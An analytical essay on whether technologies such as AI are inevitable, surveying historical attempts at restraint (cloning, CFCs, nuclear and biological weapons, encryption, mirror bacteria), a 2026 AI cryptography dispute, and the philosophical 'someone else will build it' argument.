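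Some statistical evidence also suggests that the strength of competition matters. In a study published in 2021 and summarised in PoliSciData's *How Global Competition Accelerates National Technology Adoption*, Helen Milner and Sondre Ulvund Solstad found that, over the past two hundred years, countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among many states than when a few states held most of it. Changes in the distribution of power came before changes in the rate of adoption, which is consistent with a causal effect. The study supports Dafoe's mechanism, but it also suggests that the pressure to adopt varies with political circumstances. Because it measures how fast countries adopted technologies, it doesn't show whether they could have agreed to do without one.

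Dafoe suggests that determinists and their opponents may each be right at different scales. Over several centuries and many countries, the societies that fell behind tend to disappear from view, and history looks like steady progress. Someone who studies one country over ten years sees the effects of committees, lawsuits and accidents. Most decisions about AI concern a few countries over a few years, the scale at which competitive selection is least reliable, although a very large advantage would speed it up.

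The argument also requires that a technology give an advantage to whoever adopts it. A better rifle helps the army that carries it. But if a superintelligent system would escape its developers' control, building one would give them no advantage, and a country that understood this would have no competitive reason to build it. Competition could still push countries into building it if they misjudged the danger, or if each thought a small chance of disaster was worth a large chance of victory. In those cases, the outcome would depend partly on mistaken beliefs or an appetite for risk, both of which people can change.

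Critics object that Barnett and colleagues treat humanity's present lack of coordination as permanent. Unlike the stream in their metaphor, governments can make agreements and sometimes keep them. The objection seems right, since competition puts anyone who abstains alone at a disadvantage but doesn't make abstaining together impossible. It doesn't establish how often such agreements hold, which has to be judged from the historical record. Barnett and colleagues cite nuclear weapons and encryption in their favour and explain away human cloning.

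### How early choices last

Barnett and colleagues compare the course of technology to water finding the lowest point in a valley. The comparison assumes that the water's path does not change the valley's shape. Economists who study *path dependence* examine cases where this kind of assumption fails because each person who chooses a technology makes it more attractive to the next. This may happen because users share spare parts and training, for example, or because manufacturers learn from practice.

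The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in the 1980s how this can lead everybody to an inferior technology. In an invented example along the same lines, technology A is worth 10 units to its first user and gains 1 unit with each further user, while technology B is worth only 6 at first but gains 3 with each further user.

| Earlier users of that technology | Value of A to the next user | Value of B to the next user |
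|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 13 | 15 |

If people choose one after another, each for their own benefit, the first takes A because it is worth 10 and B is worth only 6. For the second, A is worth 11 and B is still worth 6, so the second also takes A, as does everyone after that. Nobody ever uses B, although it would have been better for everyone from the fourth user onwards. If a government instead pays the first two people enough to choose B, the third finds that B is worth 12 and A still only 10, and takes B without being paid. The government can then stop paying, and people will keep choosing B.

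In this example, the easiest course leads to the worse of two outcomes, and a temporary push permanently changes the result. That contradicts the claim that barriers and encouragement can only cause delay. How often real technologies behave this way is disputed. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David described as an early accident that typists could no longer escape, but later economists questioned whether the alternatives were any better. Path dependence also requires at least two technologies that could do the job. It can affect which kind of powerful AI people build, but it gives no reason to think they will build none.

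Sociologists who study the *social construction of technology* raise a different objection. They deny that anyone can call a design the most efficient without saying for whom. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the bicycle as an example. In the 1870s, athletic young men found a bicycle with a very high front wheel fast and excitingly dangerous, while many women and older men found it unsafe. Engineers introduced air-filled tyres mainly to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at the tyres until riders who used them began to win. The low-wheeled "safety" bicycle drove out its rivals only after groups of users had more or less agreed on what a good bicycle was.

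The history of the bicycle supports both sides, however. Different groups wanted different things, and their preferences influenced what manufacturers built. But cyclists all over the world ended up riding much the same machine, and a determinist could reasonably say it was the best solution all along.

Thomas Hughes, a historian who studied the growth of electricity networks, proposed a compromise called *technological momentum*. Like Collingridge, he thought that people can change a technology most easily while it is young. Once it has factories, trained workers and investors who want their money back, it begins to influence society more than society influences it. One of his examples was a dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, which the United States government began during the First World War to power explosives production. The war ended before the dam was finished, but the government completed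 it anyway and spent years arguing about how to use it, until it became part of a scheme to supply electricity to the region.

People create a technology's momentum and can sometimes direct it to another use, as they did with the dam, even when the technology looks from outside as if physics were driving it. Hughes's account suggests that a course of development can become nearly inevitable without having been so from the start. If so, Barnett and colleagues could be roughly right about AI now that companies have committed enormous sums to it, but they would be wrong to say the future was always fixed.

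Jedlička applies several of these ideas to AI. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, who said that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. People make choices when they invent something and again when they use it. Jedlička criticises forecasts in which AI gradually takes over society and nobody organises any effective opposition, though he grants that determinists usefully point out hard physical limits. The door metaphor is weak because it leaves out the other people who may adopt the technology. Dafoe's mechanism explains why someone might adopt a technology they would much rather have kept out of use.

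### Making a substitute

Barnett and colleagues accept that people can hold back some technologies. They say nuclear power is easy to give up because coal, gas and hydroelectric power do the same job at a similar price, and that the real test is a technology with unique abilities. Drago replies that people can create a substitute where none existed, as they did with renewable energy. For a long time no alternative to fossil fuels could compete on price. Governments and investors supported solar and wind power through their unprofitable years because they were worried about the climate, and renewable electricity can now compete.

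This is probably the most useful reply to Barnett and colleagues, because it starts from something they concede. If a technology is hard to resist only when nothing can replace it, people who want to resist it can work on developing a replacement. The history of solar power also resembles the invented example above, in that early payments reduced the need for later ones.

By subsidizing solar panels, people changed the order in which cheap solar power and other technologies arrived, even if, as Barnett and colleagues could argue, cheap panels were always physically possible and would have come eventually. Barnett and colleagues claim that this order is fixed too. Solar power is an imperfect comparison for AI, though. A kilowatt-hour is the same whether it comes from coal or sunlight, so solar power could replace coal without customers having to accept anything worse. A safer kind of AI would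 have to match the abilities that make the dangerous kind attractive, and nobody knows yet whether it could. Solar power also took decades to become cheap, and people went on burning coal in the meantime.

Drago's more general complaint is that Barnett and colleagues narrow their claim as the essay goes on. They first say that technologies in general appear almost spontaneously once they are possible, and later that only those with overwhelming advantages are bound to arrive. He thinks this makes their position unfalsifiable, since they can dismiss any technology that people have done without as not useful enough. He is right that the claim narrows, but it is unfalsifiable only if one judges a technology's usefulness by whether people adopted it. One could instead ask engineers and generals to estimate its advantages before anybody has decided to build it, and then see whether it gets built.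 Barnett and colleagues have not done this.

He also suggests that people who truly believed their cause inevitable would not need to recruit anyone to it, and compares the founders of Mechanize to Marx, who predicted a revolution but also wrote a pamphlet calling for one. This objection is weaker. An outcome can be inevitable partly because people will work for it, just as, in Chrysippus's example, a sick person can be fated to recover by seeing a doctor. The founders may simply expect that if they don't recruit engineers, another company will.

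Other critics stress how much has depended on single people. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm, and he may have prevented a nuclear war. His decision is an excellent reason to reject the view that outcomes are fixed, but it does little to show that inventions aren't, since he had no influence on whether nuclear missiles existed. His case suggests that an outcome can remain open long after the technology behind it has arrived.

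### A determinist's objection

The sound parts of the argument support a narrower conclusion. Inventions do depend on earlier ones, and when many capable people pursue an invention, losing one of them rarely matters. Such an invention will very probably arrive if it also gives its users a large and quick advantage, nothing else can replace it, and rivals cannot agree to leave it alone. This may well describe AI today, but people might change each of these conditions. The argument also does not show that technologies arrive in a fixed order or that all societies settle on one design.

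A person can accept most of this and still reject the conclusion Barnett and colleagues draw from it. *Water Above the Ocean* is by a self-described technological determinist who thinks that how a society produces things largely shapes what kind of society it becomes. Rice farmers, for instance, need more cooperation than wheat farmers because they have to share irrigation. But *Water Above the Ocean* also points out that much of the world's water is not in the sea. Some of it is in mountain lakes, and some has been frozen for more than a million years. Similarly, the Amish still farm with horses in one of the richest countries on earth.

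The Amish are a less encouraging example than the glaciers, because a state with modern weapons and industry protects them. *Water Above the Ocean* grants that in feudal times stronger neighbours would have conquered less efficient societies. A small group can stay out of the competition if someone else competes on its behalf. The whole world can't do this, although it would also have no outside rival to fear.

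The essay argues more convincingly that people's decisions can still affect how an inevitable outcome comes about. In its view, the British Empire was bound to lose its colonies because Britain was too small to keep governing such distant places. But Canada and Australia became independent gradually and peacefully, while in India the process displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

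The author also argues that determinism gives a reason to doubt the optimism of Barnett and colleagues. If the way a society produces things shapes how its rulers treat people, that treatment may change when production no longer needs people. Governments funded by oil often treat their citizens worse than governments that depend on their citizens' work, and full automation might put every government in the same position as the oil-funded ones. Barnett and colleagues predict that people will flourish in such an economy, but a consistent determinist would ask what could make their rulers share the wealth.

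## What past attempts to stop technologies stopped

Past attempts provide evidence on whether people can hold a technology back, but "stopping" a technology can mean several things. A government may forbid research, or only production, or only one use. The table describes eight attempts.

| Technology | What people stopped | For how long | Substitutes | What kept advancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
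| Human reproductive cloning | Births of cloned children | Since 1997 | Other fertility treatments | Animal cloning, stem-cell research |
| Heritable gene editing | Births from edited embryos, apart from three known children | Since 2015 | Testing embryos for inherited disease | Gene editing in patients |
| Recombinant DNA | Two classes of experiment | About seven months, followed by safety rules | Weakened bacteria for the same experiments | The whole field |
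| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Production for nearly all uses | Since 1996 in rich countries and 2010 elsewhere | Other refrigerants and propellants | Refrigeration and air conditioning |
| Biological weapons | Open state programmes, but not the secret Soviet one | Since 1975 | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Microbiology |
| Nuclear weapons | Their spread to most countries | Since 1970 | Alliance with a nuclear power | Warhead and missile design |
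| Mirror-image bacteria | Attempts to build them, as far as anyone knows | Since December 2024 | Making mirror-image molecules chemically | Most synthetic biology |
| Strong encryption | Exports of strong American products | Until 2000 | Foreign and free software | Cryptography everywhere |

In each of these cases, people gave up a product, a use or a narrow line of experiments, but work in the wider scientific field continued.

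### Cloned and edited babies

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then outlawed the cloning of babies, although the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005 and the United States still has no federal law against it. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 that it had cloned a baby, but it never produced any evidence. As far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person in the 29 years since the announcement about Dolly.

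Other kinds of cloning continued. Breeders clone horses and pets, and in 2013 a laboratory in Oregon made stem cells from cloned human embryos. By then researchers had a substitute for much of the medical use of such cells, because the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka had found a way to turn ordinary adult cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells.

Restraint was also fairly easy because cloning usually fails. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts. When a team in Shanghai cloned monkeys two decades later, it transferred 79 embryos into 21 females and got two healthy babies. Anyone who tried this with people would have to put many women through failed pregnancies, so the record doesn't show how well the bans would hold if cloning became safe.

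A scientist did break the rule against heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants inherit. At a summit in 2015, scientists from several countries agreed that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until they had settled questions of safety and public consent. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins, and a third child followed. A court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison.

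Nobody has announced another birth of a gene-edited child. Doctors have begun treating patients with gene edits that the patients' children will not inherit, and in 2023 British regulators approved the first such treatment, for sickle-cell disease and a related disorder. Most couples who risk passing on a serious disease can already have their embryos tested and choose one without it, so there is little medical demand for heritable editing. At least one American company has nonetheless raised money to find out whether it can be made safe.

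### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment that joined DNA from different organisms. One would have given bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would have put DNA from tumour viruses into them. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with precautions. Experiments that seemed riskier required more secure laboratories, and some remained off limits. One precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

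The pause lasted those seven months, and there is no sign that anyone broke it. Government guidelines followed in 1976, and officials relaxed them within a few years as the feared accidents did not happen. A new company, Genentech, had bacteria producing human insulin by 1978. Asilomar is therefore a good example of pacing, because scientists stopped briefly and resumed once they had agreed on how to continue.

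Asilomar is a weaker example for industries that are already competing, because Berg's group asked for its pause two years before Genentech was founded. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits Asilomar with keeping research from getting ahead of what people knew about its risks, but adds that commercial rivals rarely hold back as scientific ones sometimes do. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

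### Chemicals that destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap chemicals that manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Rich countries stopped making CFCs for nearly all uses by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. The ban has worked well enough that scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 condition in the 2060s.

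People kept their refrigerators, so this is as clear a case as leaded petrol of removing a harm while the technology advanced. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its research on substitute chemicals around 1981, when new regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when an agreement looked likely again. Factories started making the main replacement for refrigerators only around 1990. It eventually proved good enough, but governments had committed themselves before it was on the market, and their commitment was much of the reason anyone finished developing it.

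Enforcement was imperfect. Around 2012, emissions of one banned CFC began to rise again, and scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the scientists published their measurements. The most common replacements also turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too.

### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the armed forces destroyed their stocks over the next few years. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling such weapons. It allows research for defence and has no inspectors.

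The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug business. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

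The treaty failed for almost twenty years to stop the largest biological weapons programme in history. It probably helped keep other states from starting programmes, and it made the weapons shameful enough that the Soviet Union hid them, which limited how it could use them to threaten anyone. But the Americans gave up relatively little in 1969, because they had nuclear weapons and their military doubted that germs were reliable in battle.

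### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President Kennedy said there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975 unless efforts to prevent it succeeded. There were at most seven in 1975, counting Israel, which has never admitted to having the bomb, and India, which had tested a device but not built an arsenal. There are nine today, not counting South Africa, which built six bombs and then dismantled them.

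Kennedy's forecast was conditional, so the low number does not prove him wrong. Governments did what he hoped they would. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and the United States promised to defend its allies and put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan when they began looking into building bombs. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. If each of the nine current nuclear powers accounts for one programme, 71% to 76% of the programmes ended without a lasting arsenal.

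That figure exaggerates how much restraint was voluntary. Some programmes hardly got beyond discussion, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. Restraint also limited only the spread of nuclear weapons. The countries that had them kept improving them, and Sweden's decision to abandon its programme would have done little to reassure anyone who feared a war between the superpowers.

### Whether weapons knowledge can be lost

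In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that people could, in a qualified sense, uninvent the bomb, contrary to a common view. Their argument depends on *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people have but cannot fully write down, like a cook's sense of when the dough is ready. From the history of the weapons and the recollections of their designers, they conclude that building a bomb takes a good deal of this skill. If design stopped and the designers retired without training anyone, the skill would be lost even though the documents remained. A later generation would have to do something closer to reinventing the bomb than copying it.

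A later episode supports them. One type of American warhead contains a secret material code-named Fogbank. When the government decided in 2000 to refurbish those warheads, it found that the factory was gone, the records were poor and nearly everyone who had made Fogbank had left. Engineers spent years and tens of millions of dollars recovering the process. The new material did not work properly at first, because modern methods removed an impurity that the original makers had not known was essential.

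But the engineers did succeed, within a decade. Anyone rebuilding a bomb from nothing would also know that it can work, which the first designers did not. Simple designs need less skill than advanced ones. The Americans were confident enough in their uranium bomb to drop it on Hiroshima without testing it first. So lost skill could make rebuilding a bomb take years instead of months, which might give other countries time to notice, but it would not make rebuilding impossible.

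Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, extends the idea beyond the designers. Ritchie argues that disarmament becomes hard to reverse as a country takes apart the materials, skills and institutions that sustain its weapons, and as people stop thinking of the weapons as normal.

AI would probably be harder to forget. Training a frontier model takes tacit skill too, and Borretti notes that the few people who have it move from one leading company to another. But a finished model is a file that keeps its abilities indefinitely, even after its designers retire. Anyone who has the file can copy and run it, and a capable model can help its users with the engineering.

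### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules of life can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, and every known organism uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They thought nobody could build one for at least a decade. They asked researchers not to try and funders not to pay for the work, unless new evidence showed it would be safe.

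Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror cells, which gave the warning unusual force. They also proposed narrow limits, similar to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment. Chemists can go on making mirror-image molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Scientists still disagree about the steps between making these molecules and making a mirror cell, such as building a mirror version of the machinery cells use to make proteins.

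The halt on mirror bacteria is the only one that people called long before the organism could be made, so it is the best answer so far to Collingridge's worry that warnings come too late. It is also the least tested, because nobody has yet had to give up a mirror bacterium that was within reach, and nobody stands to make a fortune from one.

### Encryption in the 1990s

For much of the twentieth century, the American government treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. In the 1990s, companies could generally sell abroad only products with short keys, often of 40 bits. A computer that tries a billion keys a second can try every 40-bit key in 18 minutes, but it would need about 10²² years to try every 128-bit key. The government also promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while letting officials keep a spare key.

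Both policies failed. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, which soon spread abroad. Supporters later printed its code as a book, because the export rules did not cover books, and volunteers overseas scanned it back into computers. Hardly anyone bought the Clipper chip. The government relaxed most of the export rules in 2000.

Barnett and colleagues use this case as an example of a restriction that failed, and they are broadly right, though they exaggerate in places. They write that the government prosecuted developers and that its efforts collapsed within five years. In fact, the government investigated Zimmermann for about three years but never charged him, and the export rules remained in force for nearly seven years after the Clipper chip was announced. The rules also did lasting harm. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still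 accepted the weak keys designed for export, which gave attackers a way in.

The controls were meant to stop people from using public knowledge in a product that costs nothing to copy. Secrecy has sometimes worked better when only a few people had the knowledge. British government mathematicians worked out public-key cryptography, the basis of secure websites, by 1974 and kept it secret, but American academics had reinvented it by 1977. Around 1974, IBM researchers discovered a powerful method of breaking ciphers and kept it secret after consulting the National Security Agency (NSA). That secret lasted until about 1990, when two academics published the same method.

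### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

In 2026 the US government tried to slow the search for weaknesses in encryption rather than the spread of strong ciphers. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three AI companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) told the government they were progressing unexpectedly fast on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause that work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies paused.

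Accounts of the request differ. Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes it as a request to confine such research to tightly defined teams that coordinate with the agency, which is much less than a halt. The forum user interstice (2026), who reposted VandeHei's article, highlighted its report that the NSA had also privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. That would restrict the models' release, but companies could still do research with them.

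In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, the newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings, and were withholding their methods and strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping people develop attacks. They did not announce a pause, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, said the statement appeared to confirm that the tests were continuing.

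The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT and winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports caution about publishing discoveries but opposes slowing discovery itself. She argues that people trust ciphers because they have survived attacks, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

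Her argument depends on the risk of theft, as an invented example shows. Suppose the world needs four years to replace a weak cipher at its normal pace but only one if it hurries, and a hostile government will find the weakness independently in three years. If the AI companies never look for the weakness, nobody hurries, and the cipher is exposed for a year. If they look now and warn everyone, the replacement is finished two years before the hostile government finds the weakness. But if a spy steals the discovery immediately, the cipher is again exposed for a year. On these figures, looking is better as long as theft is less likely than independent discovery.

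The example supports Goldwasser's position on whether the companies should have looked, but it gives less support to her position on what they should do next, because the warning has already gone out. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum methods faster, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Turning a known weakness into a working attack would add little to that warning and would create something more valuable to steal. Pausing only that step would be consistent with her support for careful disclosure, though not with everything she says about research.

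Better mathematics makes an old cipher insecure by definition, but it need not lead to the harm people fear, which is that someone will read their messages. Replacing the cipher protects messages sent afterwards, but not those an eavesdropper has already recorded.

### Two surveys of restraint

Two research projects have tried to collect such cases systematically. For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely effects of AI, looked for technologies that somebody could have expected to gain a great deal from but gave up because using them would have harmed others. The researchers brainstormed, asked other people and searched related writing for candidates, then picked promising ones to study with a standard set of questions.

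Jeffrey Heninger completed three studies, which AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises:

- Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet might cost $1–10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1–10 trillion, but nobody has done it, and opponents have blocked even small experiments.
- Many countries have banned nuclear power or made it very expensive. Safety rules in the United States raised the cost of building a reactor about tenfold.
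- Trials that deliberately infect volunteers might have brought covid vaccines more than a month sooner. Nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

The main finding is that social norms can be very strong, especially when regulations back them, partly because regulators are blamed when something they approve goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well. Scientists have unusual influence while a field is small. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on research into cooling the planet, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold in two years. Stopping people from using a technology also slows its improvement. The cost of nuclear power fell as countries built more reactors, until regulation and public opposition intervened around 1970.

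People can evidently stop valuable technologies, but these findings are no reason to expect that they will stop the right ones. The summary describes public support for the present nuclear safety rules as badly mistaken. Opponents of cooling the planet objected that nobody had shown it was safe, but they also prevented the experiments that could have done so.

AI Impacts' greatest doubt about the three cases is how much of the benefit any company or government could have kept, even though the benefit to society was enormous. A drug company that sped up its vaccine by a month, for example, would have saved many lives without necessarily earning much more. If the decision-makers stood to gain little, they had little incentive to go ahead. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs, human genetic engineering and various weapons as further plausible cases, but nobody on the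 project has investigated them.

Maas's survey is much broader and shallower. It lists about 160 candidate cases, many of which need much more analysis, and includes delays as well as deliberate refusals. People wove for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. The refusals include radioactive dust weapons, which three countries abandoned, and the physicist Edward Teller's idea for a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

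Not all of these are convincing. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars in the early twentieth century to buyers who found petrol engines more masculine and better suited to touring, but petrol cars could also travel much further without stopping. Others, such as a French hovertrain and an early Soviet computer network, were stopped by vested interests or bureaucratic rivalry. Maas accepts that motives are hard to establish and finds that only "a few cases" seem to reflect real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion. He still thinks governments and companies have held back more often than their interests would suggest, and more often than people predicted at the time.

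He is cautious about AI. Past projects were easier to cancel when they took a long time, had uncertain results and earned nothing along the way, or when a single institution controlled them. AI companies, by contrast, sell useful products at every stage, and several of them compete. AI Impacts adds that inspectors can easily recognise a nuclear power station under construction, whereas a data centre training a dangerous model may look like one updating a search engine.

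### Substitutes and slow advantages

Barnett and colleagues reply to such lists that people forgo a technology only if something else can replace it or its advantages are slow to arrive. Their main example of a technology that people could not forgo is nuclear weapons.

Much of the record fits this pattern. Heritable editing, mirror bacteria and CFCs all had adequate substitutes, at least eventually. Researchers resumed work on recombinant DNA within a year because it had no substitute and promised large profits. Cooling the planet also fits, even though nothing else would work as cheaply or as fast, because the country that paid for it would share the benefit with everyone and gain no advantage over its rivals.

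Nuclear weapons fit less well than Barnett and colleagues suppose. Although humanity did not forgo them, most of the countries that considered building them did, including several that could have succeeded. Many of these had an American promise of protection, which one could call a substitute, but allies created that substitute by making promises. An adviser in 1963 who looked only at the weapon's unique power would have predicted far more nuclear states than there are. The case suggests that a few powerful countries can persuade many others to abstain, but not that anyone can persuade the powerful countries.

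The reply also depends on substitutes already existing. People had to create the substitutes for CFCs, just as they had to create solar power, and they created the CFC substitutes largely because a ban was coming.

Some of the failures Barnett and colleagues cite are also less complete than they suggest. They say Catholic monarchies censored the printing press but failed to curb Protestantism. That is true of much of northern Europe, but Protestantism never took firm hold in Spain or Italy, where censors and inquisitors were most thorough. The censors were trying to stop one use of the press, not the press itself, and in those countries they largely succeeded, though they caused terrible suffering.

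The narrowest version of the reply still stands, because none of these cases shows the whole world permanently giving up a technology that would have given its owners a quick, overwhelming advantage they could not get any other way. But very few technologies have met that description, and the clearest example, the atomic bomb, was built in secret during a world war, before anyone could try to negotiate. There is therefore almost no historical evidence of what happens when the leading countries see such a technology coming in peacetime and try to agree not to develop it.

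### What the sample cannot show

Neither survey shows how often restraint succeeds. AI Impacts looked for and found technologies that people had resisted, but calculating a success rate also requires knowing how many comparably tempting technologies people did not resist. If all 160 of Maas's candidates were genuine, they would be 80% of the total if there had been 200 tempting technologies, but 1.6% if there had been 10,000. Barnett and colleagues are just as selective in choosing examples for the opposite view.

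Maas points out a bias in the opposite direction. People remember the weapons that countries built, but a proposal that a committee rejected may be recorded only in a footnote. People who come across such a proposal tend to assume that it would never have worked. There may therefore be many more cases of restraint than anyone has listed, though nobody can count them.

The record is also short. If the chance of somebody, somewhere, cloning a baby were constant at nearly 10% a year, there would still be a 5% probability of getting through 29 years without one. The absence of cloned babies since Dolly is therefore not enough to rule out a risk that high with confidence. A ban with a 10% chance of failing each year would almost certainly fail within a century. For mirror bacteria, two years without anyone making them are compatible, by the same test, with a yearly chance of 78%, although the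 technical difficulty makes the true figure far lower for now.

Some apparent successes may be undiscovered failures. In 1985, a historian listing successful attempts to stop a technology could reasonably have put the Biological Weapons Convention near the top. Nixon had ordered the American stocks destroyed, more than a hundred countries had joined, and the Soviet government had blamed the 1979 anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat. In fact, the Soviet Union was secretly running a large biological weapons program, and the anthrax had leaked from one of its military facilities.

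## The argument that someone else will build it

After President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, the Soviet Union expanded its own. People who expect rivals to behave like this often conclude that there is no point in giving up a dangerous technology. Their reasoning, known as the *replaceability argument*, usually runs as follows:

1. If I don't build the technology, someone else will.
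2. The outcome will then be just as bad, or worse.
3. So if I refuse to build it, I achieve nothing, or do harm.

The argument concerns what one person, company or country can change. It does not show that the outcome will occur whatever everybody does. Even if it is sound, the technology might be able to advance without the feared outcome, though whoever makes the argument could not help bring that about.

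### A job in weapons research

In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) discussed a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research but says, correctly, that somebody else would take the job. Most people would not accept this excuse from a hired killer or a torturer, whom an employer could also replace. Still, Glover judged actions by their consequences, and he thought the argument was hard to answer for anyone who does so.

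People sometimes say instead that their own contribution is too small to matter. In reply, Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl and claims to have harmed nobody, since no villager would notice the loss, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that when harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for a share of it. If a thousand researchers together bring superintelligence forward by a year, each accounts for nearly nine hours of that year.

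The weapons scientist has a better excuse than the bandits, because a replacement would do the same share of the work. Drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, Glover rejected the reply "What if everyone did that?" because a full description of what the scientist does has to include the fact that someone equally qualified would otherwise take the job. If every scientist in that position took the job, the result would be no worse than if this one did. Ignoring what other people will do can also lead to terrible advice, such as telling a country to disarm because the world would be better if every country did, even if it would be the only one to do so.

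In *Contra Scott on SURA* (November 2026), Vitalik Buterin uses a version of this test against AI companies that race ahead of less careful rivals to gain time for safety work. He argues that every side in a conflict tends to think it is the good one, so a rule that the good side should build first encourages everyone to race. A company could answer, as Glover might, that it races only because its rivals will race anyway. But if several companies each believe they are the most careful, at most one of them is right, so a company's belief in its own carefulness is weak evidence that a replacement would be worse.

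Glover found replies more convincing when they consider the other effects of taking or refusing the job. The scientist could look for more useful research, which the other applicants might not do if they turned the job down. Refusing on principle may also make weapons research a little less respectable, and it lets the scientist campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job intending to work as slowly as possible would have to lie constantly, and might find it hard to stay honest elsewhere.

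These effects do not always outweigh the reasons for taking the job. Glover imagined an obscure scientist with a large family and little chance of other work, whose refusal would go unnoticed, unlike a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell. Obscure people may now find it easier to get attention. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. His announcement had 170 million views five days later, when Smith (2026) reproduced it in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. The hundredth such resignation would presumably attract much less attention.

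One person's choice can also affect how many others choose the same thing, a process Glover called a *spiral*. In a run on a currency, for example, each person who refuses to buy it makes others trust it less. If each resignation from an AI company leads on average to 0.5 more, ten initial resignations will bring the total to 20. If each leads to 0.9 more, the total will be 100. Nobody knows the right figure for AI, and Glover warned that it is very hard to tell where a spiral will begin or how fast it will grow.

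Some people would refuse the job even if refusing changed nothing. Glover discussed a principle from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not with my help. He admired people who lived by this principle but thought it could lead them to put their own moral purity above other people's lives. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, soldiers about to shoot twenty prisoners offer to free nineteen if a passing traveller shoots the other one. Glover thought the traveller should accept. An AI researcher is rarely in that position, since nobody can promise that building a dangerous system will save anyone.

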